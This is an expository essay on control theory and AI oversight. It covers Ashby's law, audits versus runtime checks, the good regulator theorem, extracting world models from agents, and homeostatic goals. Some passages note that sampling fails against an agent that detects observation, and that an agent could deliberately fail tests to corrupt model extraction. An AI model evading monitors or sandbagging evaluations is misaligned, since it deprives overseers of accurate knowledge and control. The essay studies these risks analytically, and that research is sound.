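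Four possible messages are not quite enough. The controller can locate the deviation only to within an interval. Four messages let it narrow this to a quarter of the interval, but by the next step that quarter has stretched to the old interval's full width, and noise makes it slightly wider. The interval therefore grows forever. With five messages, the controller can narrow it to a fifth, which stretches to only four-fifths of the old width and leaves room for the noise. If noise adds one unit of width per step, the interval settles at five units.

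When errors in a system grow in several independent directions, the bits required for each direction add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. A noisy channel must still have a capacity of at least the logarithm of the growth factor, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

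According to the theorem, the amount of feedback a controller needs depends on how fast errors grow, not on the number of states. If deviations die out by themselves, the controller needs no feedback to keep them bounded. Applied loosely to AI, this suggests that an agent whose mistakes compound needs closer oversight than one that merely has many possible actions. However, the equation is linear, and an agent that writes software probably has no single growth factor.

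### The case against audits and human review

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) applies Ashby's law to companies that rely on periodic audits of their AI agents. An audit acts once, while the agents keep choosing new sequences of actions. Janssen concludes that an audit is the wrong class of tool as the only form of oversight, and adds that this is "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

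Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, go further. They argue that the variety of agents grows with their number, tools and autonomy while human variety stays fixed, so that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their condition for adequate oversight is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

In the condition H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty that remains once the state of the oversight system is known. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the oversight system and the agents' behaviour, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore satisfies the condition, so it can't be used to show that human oversight fails. Even an overseer whose state never changes satisfies it, because both sides are then zero.

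Their second condition is V(human) × G ≥ V(agents), where G is the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries. This one could fail, and Telukunta and colleagues want companies to block deployment whenever it does. To do that, companies would need numbers for both varieties.

The data-rate theorem shows more clearly what is wrong with rare audits. Suppose an error quadruples at each step and the overseer checks every tenth step. Each check must then supply more than 20 bits, which is not much for an audit report, but a deviation of one unit can grow to about a million before the check. The problem is delay, as in Wiener's argument. If errors stay small between audits and people can reverse them, the theorem gives no reason to object to rare audits.

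Some good arguments against relying on audits or tests do not use Ashby's law. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, for example, that reviewers who see only an agent's outputs miss some kinds of error, that developers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, and that testing long sequences is too expensive for most companies. These are claims about real agents and reviewers, so evidence could support or weaken them.

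### Counting the variety of an agent

The variety of an AI system depends on which differences the observer cares about. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts, which is about 16,600 bits. If the overseer only wants to know whether the text contains a password, the variety is one bit. Both counts are correct. Ashby warned that one real object can provide many equally plausible "systems", and that the answer to a question may depend on which one the observer chooses.

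He was less careful when he applied the law to dictators, writing that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he granted that only the future could test this. The figure leaves out everybody who carried out Hitler's orders. The gain G in *The CASE Framework* is an attempt to include that kind of help, but G is no easier to measure.

A reviewer's variety is just as elastic. Someone with an "approve" button and a "reject" button can block any number of different harmful actions, despite having one bit per decision against 16,600. The premise of Ashby's law fails here because every rejected action has the same outcome: nothing happens.

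The reviewer still has to know which button to press. Suppose a fleet proposes 100,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The uncertainty about whether any given action is harmful is 0.0114 bits, so sorting a day's actions correctly takes about 1,140 bits. One of Ashby's signallers could in principle send that in under ten minutes. Finding out which actions are harmful is harder, and neither Ashby's law nor Touchette and Lloyd's bound accounts for that work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues which found that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify, a pattern that a shortage of buttons doesn't explain.

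A reviewer could also reject everything, which takes no information. This would regulate the agents perfectly but make them useless. People want to block all the variety that comes from a draught but only some of an agent's, and Ashby's law does not distinguish useful variety from harmful variety.

### Restricting, filtering and sampling

Ashby thought a small regulator could sometimes cope with a large system. It could accept a lower standard, acquire more capacity, or look for constraints, which are patterns that make the disturbances less varied than they first appear. If the regulator's capacity is fixed and the standard must be kept, he thought finding a constraint was the only hope.

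Restrictions constrain an agent from outside. An agent without internet access, for example, can't email a password to a stranger, so the overseer needs no response to that event. This avoids the conclusion of the audit argument, but it also prevents the agent from doing useful work online.

A subtler restriction is to check each action before it happens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that does this for a whole fleet of agents, taking into account the steps that led up to each action. Those steps matter because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. In a case Janssen describes, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk, which software can't detect if it examines each action on its own.

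The same case shows the weakness of filtering. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible or unusual ones to people. Human reviewers then don't have to match the agents' variety alone, since the rules and the reviewers together make up the regulator. But if the filter treats a leak as an ordinary message, it won't send it to the reviewers, however skilled they are. Using AI models as the filter may not solve this, because *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that they face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

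How well sampling works depends on whether faults repeat. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of actions has only a 5% chance of catching a one-off disaster before it happens. But if the same fault occurs 100 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the developers can then fix it everywhere. Agents that run on the same model probably share many faults, which is the sort of constraint Ashby recommended looking for. The calculation would not hold for an agent that can tell when it is being watched.

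### Measuring oversight directly

A company can measure how well people oversee agents without counting anyone's variety. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent, and what share of planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the company must slow the agents down, pause some of them or add reviewers. Planted errors also help with the limitation that Ashby found in thermostats, because they give reviewers a signal when real failures are rare, without the harm a real failure would cause.

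If reviewers catch fewer planted errors as their workload rises, that will not specifically support Ashby's law, because fatigue could also explain it.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured scalable oversight, which includes methods for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess. A player's rating in a particular game rose roughly linearly with its general capability, but was flat where the player was too weak to compete or had nothing more to gain. Against a system 400 points stronger in general capability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, where models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and 10.0% of the time in Backdoor Code, where the overseer looks for a flaw hidden in a program. The rates for two other games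 were 13.5% and 9.4%.

Ashby's law did not predict any of these numbers, and different numbers would not have refuted it. A judge in a two-sided debate picks one of two answers, so its responses have a variety of one bit whether it is a weak model or a strong one, yet its success changes with its capability. Counting the judge's internal states instead would make variety little more than a new name for capability.

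The law is more useful for finding out whether an overseer lacks information or ability. Suppose agents make 16 equally common kinds of mistake, each with its own remedy, and a reviewer sees only a summary that sorts them into four categories. Even the best reviewer can choose the right remedy at most a quarter of the time. A developer could test whether a real system has this problem by giving the same reviewers a more detailed summary and, separately, giving the old summary to better reviewers. If only the better reviewers improve the results, this system did not need a more detailed summary, though the law itself still holds.

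Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts will answer the same questions about what agents did, such as whether confidential information crossed a barrier. The first panel will get a plain log of actions, the second will also see which pieces of information came from which, and the third will get those links plus legal categories for the events. Janssen predicts that a longer log will not make up for missing links and categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about how events relate, Janssen accepts that the proposed standard for records is false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report contains the protocol but no results.

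## The good regulator theorem: must a controller contain a model?

A regulator needs enough responses, and it also has to match them to the disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that this matching requires a model of the system. If they were right, alignment researchers would know that every capable AI agent contains a model of what it regulates, even before examining the agent. Their proof does not support the claim in their title. Later work has recovered parts of the claim, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proved a version for AI agents that can pursue many goals.

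### What Conant and Ashby proved

Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, wanted to settle the practical question of whether good regulation requires a model. Someone who designs traffic control for an airport usually begins by modelling the flow of aircraft, but may worry that a colleague will call the model a waste of time. A proof that a model is necessary would end that worry, and neuroscientists would know to look for models in the brain.

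In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of a system and the response of a regulator jointly produce an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system, which defines a mapping h from states to responses.

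Suppose, for example, that a system is in state A half the time and in state B half the time. State A always leads to outcome 1. In state B, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 2. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 75%, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead always picks the response that leads to outcome 1, the entropy falls to zero. A regulator can lower the entropy in this way whenever a single state leads to two outcomes, by making the likelier outcome even more likely. An optimal regulator therefore allows only one outcome per state.

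The regulator might still alternate between several responses that all lead to that outcome. Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one response per state.

They called the mapping a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". The last column of the sunny room table in the previous section is a model in this sense. It pairs 0, 1 and 2 degrees of warming with "off" and 3, 4 and 5 degrees with "on".

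Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They allowed that other regulators might do just as well without being models. They also noted that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definition.

### The criticisms

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck trying to read the paper. It uses basic notation in nonstandard ways, and he could not find a clear statement of the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. He worked out his own version of what he thought its core must be.

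The alignment researcher John Wentworth was harsher, writing in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the 1970 paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. His main objection was to the word "model". People who build a model normally reconstruct a system's variables or structure from partial information, but in the proof, a regulator that copies the system's state as its response counts as a model. So does a heater that stays on all winter, if that is the best policy, because "always on" is also a mapping from states to responses.

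Wentworth also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. The thermostat in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* has this knowledge because it measures the outside temperature fluctuations, whereas a household thermostat measures only the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby thought it better for a regulator to respond to a disturbance directly than to wait for an error. In their example, when someone blows icy air past a cow, its blood warms up without cooling first because its skin senses the cold.

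Low entropy is also a strange definition of success because, like low variety, it doesn't measure how good or bad the outcomes are. Wentworth treated this as a matter of taste and replaced entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to whoever is judging them.

Many writers still accept the title's claim. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, build on the theorem in discussing AI. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has any bearing on machine consciousness, but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model. By contrast, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, find the theorem inspiring but doubt its relevance to neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings.

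### Memory that must serve many goals

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages, first by giving the regulator evidence about the state instead of the state itself. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and ignored everything else. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to cases where the outcome is partly random. But a regulator can act this way without calculating any probabilities, since a lookup table from evidence to responses would behave identically.

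Wentworth added limited memory and an uncertain future task so that the regulator would have to contain a model. Suppose a program reads a long weather report, saves a note and deletes the report. Later it must accept or refuse a bet on whether a road will be icy. If the bet is always at even odds, one bit is enough, because the program only needs to know whether ice is more likely than not. If the bet could come at any odds, the note must contain the exact probability. For example, forecasts of 60% and 70% require different decisions when the bet is worth taking only above 65%. The wording of the report never matters, so the shortest adequate note contains only the probability.

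Wentworth's proof requires four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator must store it until more arrives.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can set many different tasks. For any two different sets of probabilities about the system, at least one possible task must call for different decisions.

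Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the early evidence, which is enough to call it a model.

A trained neural network is in a similar position. Its weights store information from the training data before the user's request arrives, and that request could be about almost anything. However, no real network is optimal, and training does not remove all the unneeded information. Wentworth's theorem therefore gives a reason to expect networks to contain models, but it does not prove that any particular network does.

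Control engineers have an older and stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a steady draught cools a room by 1°C per step, and a thermostat with a gain of 0.5 tries to keep it at the set point. The room settles 2°C too cold, because only an error of 2°C produces the 1°C of heating that cancels the draught. Engineers remove the gap by adding a running total of past errors to the controller. The total stays constant when the error is zero, just as the draught does, so it can keep cancelling the draught. It therefore serves as a model of the draught, though not of the house. Wonham (2018) recounts how engineers generalised this device to other signals, such as disturbances that rise and fall in a regular cycle. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances, even when the system's parameters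 shift a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. The usual one-line summary is broader, and *The Internal Model Principle*, a post for alignment researchers, calls it "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". The classical proof covers linear systems whose rules do not change over time, and Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that nonlinear systems have no equally complete version.

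### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have many examples of agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these examples with the 1970 slogan by changing what it means to have a model.

Their theorem concerns an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

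For example, a thermostat might have two internal states, heating and idle. At each step, the room warms by 1°C if the thermostat is heating and cools by 1°C if it is idle. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches to idle at 22°C or above and to heating at 20°C or below, and stays as it is at 21°C. The good set is all temperatures from 19°C to 25°C. If the thermostat starts heating at 20°C, the system cycles through four combinations that form a regulating set: heating at 20°C, heating at 21°C, idle at 22°C and idle at 21°C.

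An observer can now use the set to interpret the thermostat's states as beliefs. The heating state occurs with temperatures of 20 and 21, so the observer interprets it as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and likewise interprets the idle state as the belief that the room is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 20 or 21, and then heated it, would expect it to be at 21 or 22. When the thermostat reads 22, it switches to idle, and the belief attached to idle includes 22. That belief also includes 21, which the reading has ruled out, but the definition allows an agent to forget information.

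Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently with its actions and readings and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set "in disguise". The theorem also covers an organism that regulates its own temperature, so an observer can interpret the organism as having a model of its surroundings.

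The beliefs depend on the observer as well as the machine. The largest regulating set for the same thermostat has 12 combinations, heating from 19 to 24 and idle from 20 to 25. An observer who chose that set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the thermostat, even though it hasn't changed.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator, and under the theorem it has a belief about the door. But the doorstop has only one state, so the belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects has a useful model, with beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues place most creatures in artificial life between these extremes. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

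By the standards set out at the start, this is a theorem, but much of what it adds is vocabulary. It shows that a successful regulator can always be described as having beliefs, but not when that description would help predict what the regulator will do in a new situation.

### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Anyone who has these estimates can simulate the environment. A heater that is always on contains no such estimates, so it would not have a world model under this definition.

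In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to their surroundings without representing them. The DeepMind researchers asked whether this could work for an agent that handles many long tasks.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It is stationary, meaning its transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically. Every state can be reached from every other by some series of actions, so nothing that happens in the environment is irreversible.

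The agent receives a goal and acts on it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a sequence of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

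The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of any such agent determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

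√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it reaches that rate on goals of enormous depth, its behaviour still contains an accurate model.

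The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while containing almost no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident, which may be what a safety engineer most wants to learn about from it.

### How to extract the model

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then succeed at most k times in 50 attempts at the door, or press a blue button and then succeed more than k times in 50 attempts. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so a competent robot picks the likelier outcome, and the researcher can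 tell which one that is from the first button it presses.

The researcher repeats the question with increasing values of k until the robot switches from blue to red. Suppose the true probability is 0.5. There is a 56% chance of more than 24 successes, so the robot presses blue at k = 24. There is also a 56% chance of at most 25 successes, so it presses red at k = 25. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 24.5/50 = 0.49.

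Each attempt involves two subgoals, reaching the door and getting the required result. The button adds one more subgoal overall, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, as in the calculation above. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would exceed that rate if it switched at any other value of k, so the actual error here is 0.01, well below the limit of 0.075.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its behaviour can't be used to bound the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If all actions are equally likely to work, it can choose any of them, whether the shared probability is 1% or 99%. Brooks's argument therefore still holds for agents that simply react, but not for agents that are good at long series of subgoals.

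### The experiment and its weakness

The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then extracted a model from each agent's choices and compared it with the true probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
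|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience and deeper goals both made the extracted models more accurate. Beyond a goal depth of about 50, the error hardly fell further, probably because the agents' own knowledge limited the accuracy.

The most encouraging result is that the method worked on agents that violated the theorem's main assumption. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless, but the average error was still low. This matters because real agents are also very good at some tasks and hopeless at others.

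But the agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could recover it from behaviour, but not whether agents trained without a model develop one anyway, which was the question Brooks had raised. The theorem answers that question for agents that meet its assumptions. Testing it for other agents would require repeating the experiment with model-free training.

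*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, with proofs that cover agents that choose at random and environments that agents see only in part. Random choice makes the extracted model less accurate. With the same probability of 0.5, failure rate of 0.1 and depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.12 for these agents, compared with 0.075 for deterministic ones.

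Cifuentes also had to require a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks a button at random wins half the time on these two-way choices, whatever the probabilities are. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent wins, but the random agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a model if someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour. They state that this does not show the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in their sense.

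Li and colleagues would not count the table as a model. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a list of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to call such a list a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, usually a linear one, can read some feature of the world from the network's internal activity. To rule out trivial cases, they add that the network has not learned the model if an equally simple function could read the same feature directly from the input. Their definition covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions.

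The theorem implies that a competent enough agent must have the information somewhere in its network, because the network produces the behaviour. It does not show where the information is or whether a simple function could read it. Researchers can answer those questions by searching the network, but only for the features they think to look for.

Ruffini proposed a third meaning of "model", based on compression. The complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Δ is the amount by which a regulator reduces the complexity of a system's output. If a temperature record takes at least 1,000 bits to describe with the heating off and 200 bits with it on, Δ is 800 bits. The regulator contains a model to the extent that knowing its program shortens the description of the world's program. Ruffini's theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of any explanation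 of the regulated output, and the bound halves for every bit by which this shortening falls short of Δ.

This avoids assumptions about linearity or particular kinds of disturbance, but it depends on a probability that favours short programs, which may not match the regulators people build. An off switch can turn a very complicated output into a row of zeros, so it has a large Δ, but it contains almost no information about the process it stops. Such a device is improbable under the theorem, yet off switches are common. No algorithm can calculate the exact complexity of every string, so researchers would also have to estimate it with compression software.

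### Knowledge without goals

One fairly solid conclusion for alignment researchers is that an agent that succeeds at many long tasks probably has a good deal of extractable knowledge about what its actions do, even if nobody designed it to have a model. Several safety proposals depend on an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. Researchers have worried that agents will become capable in environments that people can't model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent, since that model should become more accurate as the agent improves.

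Their algorithm is far from able to do this for an AI agent at work. The test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An environment with a million states and 100 actions would have 100 trillion, and nobody has a list of the states of a company's computer network. The assumption that nothing is irreversible also fits safety poorly, since Wiener worried most about actions people can't undo.

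If extraction did become practical, it could help investigate accidents. Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes a company's only backups. If investigators extracted from the agent a model in which that command almost certainly erases the files, they would know that the agent had the information to foresee the loss. They would still not know whether it used that information, or why it went ahead.

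None of these results identify the agent's own goal. Planning uses a model and a goal to produce behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and behaviour to estimate the goal, and Richens and colleagues use behaviour and a goal to recover the model. Because the researcher supplies the goal in this last procedure, it can't reveal a different one that the agent would pursue if left to itself. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer chooses the goal too.

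An agent with a goal of its own could also spoil the extraction by deliberately failing some of the test tasks. Its choices would then no longer reflect what it knew, and the researcher might recover a false model. The researcher might still find the knowledge by looking inside the network.

Proof that an agent has a model of the system it controls is evidence of what the agent could do, but doesn't show what goals it would pursue. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, need much the same knowledge of locks.

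## Homeostatic goals compared with maximised rewards

People usually give an AI agent a score to maximise. Living bodies instead keep temperature, water and sugar near set points, and suffer from too much as well as too little. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and a co-author listed as Three Laws argue that AI systems with homeostatic goals like these would be safer. Their proposal removes some of the incentives that make maximisers dangerous, but a homeostatic agent still maximises something, and several objections are based on this.

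### Ten units and two needs

A homeostatic objective sets a target for each of several variables and penalises the squared distance from it:

Reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ is the importance of variable i. The reward reaches its maximum, zero, when every variable is at its set point.

Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between food and water, with a target of five for each and weights of 3 for food and 2 for water. A common alternative to pursuing targets is to maximise a weighted sum, 3 × food + 2 × water.

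| Food | Water | Weighted sum | Homeostatic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | −125 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | −45 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | −45 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −125 |

The weighted sum is highest when everything goes to food, because a unit of food always adds 3 and a unit of water only 2. The homeostatic reward is highest at five units of each. With only six units in total, the homeostatic agent could not reach both targets, but it would still provide for both needs, with 3.4 units of food and 2.6 of water. An agent maximising the weighted sum would again put everything into food.

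Squaring the shortfalls produces the balance. With equal weights, two shortfalls of 2 have a total penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, while a single shortfall of 4 has a penalty of 16.

### Diminishing returns, satisficing and quantilising

The weighted sum is a weak comparison because economists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit is worth less than the last. An agent that maximises 3 ln(food) + 2 ln(water) divides the ten units into six of food and four of water, so balance does not require set points. The difference appears when resources are plentiful. Given 100 units, this agent takes 60 of food and 40 of water, whereas the homeostatic agent takes five of each and leaves 90. Pihlakas and Three Laws recommend set points for needs that can be overfilled and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as accumulating money.

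Two other proposals limit how hard an agent optimises. A satisficer (the economist Herbert Simon's term) accepts any option that scores above a threshold. A quantiliser, proposed by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction. The table shows what each kind of agent would do if it could take from 1 to 20 whole units of food.

| Rule | Units it may take |
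|---|---|
| Maximise the number of units | 20 |
| Maximise with diminishing returns | 20 |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 5 | 5 to 20, all equally likely |
| Quantilise over the top 10% | 19 or 20 |
| Homeostasis with a set point of 5 | 5 |

Only the homeostatic agent avoids excess. The satisficer takes 12.5 units on average, because 20 passes its threshold as well as 5 does.

Designers can combine homeostatic goals with satisficing or quantilising, because homeostasis changes an agent's objective while the other two change how it chooses actions. For example, a satisficer with a target of 5 units that accepts any squared deviation of 1 or less would take 4, 5 or 6 units.

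Quantilising limits the chance of a disastrous action. Suppose the quantiliser draws its options from things people would do, and one in 10,000 of those is disastrous. If it picks at random from the top 10%, its chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most one in 1,000. A homeostatic agent has no such limit and may reach its set points by means that no person would consider.

### A bounded goal can still be maximised

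Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They defined "drive", D, as the distance of the body's state from its set points. One version of their formula is the sum of squared deviations, which is the homeostatic penalty with equal weights. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

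reward = D(before) − D(after)

They proved that an agent which discounts future rewards, counting them for less the later they come, maximises its total reward by exactly the behaviour that minimises its discounted deviations. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, with γ below 1, the total over an endless series of steps is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later deviations small.

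The proof depends on discounting future rewards. Suppose one agent's drive goes from 4 to 0 and stays there, while another's goes from 4 to 100 and then to 0. Without discounting, both collect a total reward of 4, even though the second agent nearly died on the way. With γ = 0.9, the first still collects 4, but the second collects −96 + 0.9 × 100 = −6.

This theorem allows homeostatic agents to be treated as reward maximisers. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses it this way, putting a homeostatic reward in the discounted sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. Homeostasis is therefore a recommendation about the shape of the reward, and an experimenter could observe the effects of that shape. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, an animal four units short of food gets a reward of 16 from a meal of four units,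 12 from a meal of two or six, and −20 from a meal of ten. With diminishing returns alone, a larger meal would never be worth less than a smaller one.

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes such behaviour without rewards. An organism treats the states it prefers as the states it expects, and acts to minimise surprise, defined as −ln p(state). Keramati and Gutkin point out that if the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−D), surprise equals the drive D plus a constant. For example, if an organism's expected temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, its surprise at temperature T is 2(T − 37)² plus a constant, which is a homeostatic penalty with a weight of 2. Active inference therefore states the same goals in new terms, and somebody still has to choose the preferred states. Its methods do differ,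 since it relies on approximate Bayesian inference, and many versions include an explicit bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty. But a designer can add a similar bonus to a reward, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* shows how to interpret the learning and choices in a reward-based model as minimising surprise.

### Several needs that must all be met

Pihlakas and Three Laws first claim that giving an agent several needs, all of which must be met, keeps it from sacrificing everything to one of them. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. The table of food and water supports this, and Pihlakas says he has used such objectives for 15 years in software that plans work schedules. This is good evidence that the method is practical but weaker evidence about safety, because scheduling software produces a timetable and can't acquire resources.

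This protects only the variables on the list, and only if designers choose the set points carefully. A squared penalty is nearly flat close to its minimum, so small breaches add very little to it. Pihlakas and Three Laws suggest a target of zero or below for harm to people. With a target of zero and a weight of 1, the first person harmed adds a penalty of 1. With a target of −5, the same harm raises the penalty from 25 to 36, an increase of 11.

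The penalty also depends on how the designer records a deviation. A group recorded as ten units short incurs a penalty of 100, but ten people recorded as one unit short each incur a total penalty of only 10. Pihlakas and Three Laws list this as an open problem, along with unreachable targets. An unreachable target stays furthest from being satisfied, so the agent may neglect everything else to pursue it unless the agent has some way to give up.

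Copying animals more closely could make an agent less safe. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of why hungry animals lose interest in other things requires a drive formula in which one need reduces the value of meeting another. One such formula is the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. Under it, pushing a safety variable two units off target raises the drive by 4 when all other needs are met, but by only about 0.85 when another need is three units off, so a desperate agent would care less about safety. With a plain sum of squares, the increase is 4 in both cases.

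Set points don't prevent Goodhart's law either. The worker at the nitroglycerin plant only had to keep the temperature within a limit, but he did this by cooling the thermometer. A target can still help when the problem comes from optimising a measure too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, stopping at the right proxy score would have avoided the fall in the gold score, but the designer would have to know roughly where to stop.

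### Rest and the hundredth paperclip

The second claim is that a homeostatic agent rests once its needs are met. In a familiar AI safety thought experiment, a machine converts everything it can reach into paperclips. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and stop.

A commenter under the post objected that an agent which wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can always make it slightly more certain that they will stay there. The squared penalty strengthens this objection. If there is a 1% chance that a thief will take all 100, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the same as for being ten paperclips short with certainty. A lock that halves the risk reduces the expected penalty by 50. If a second and third lock each halve the remaining risk, they reduce it by a further 25 and 12.5, and the reduction from adding another lock never reaches zero.

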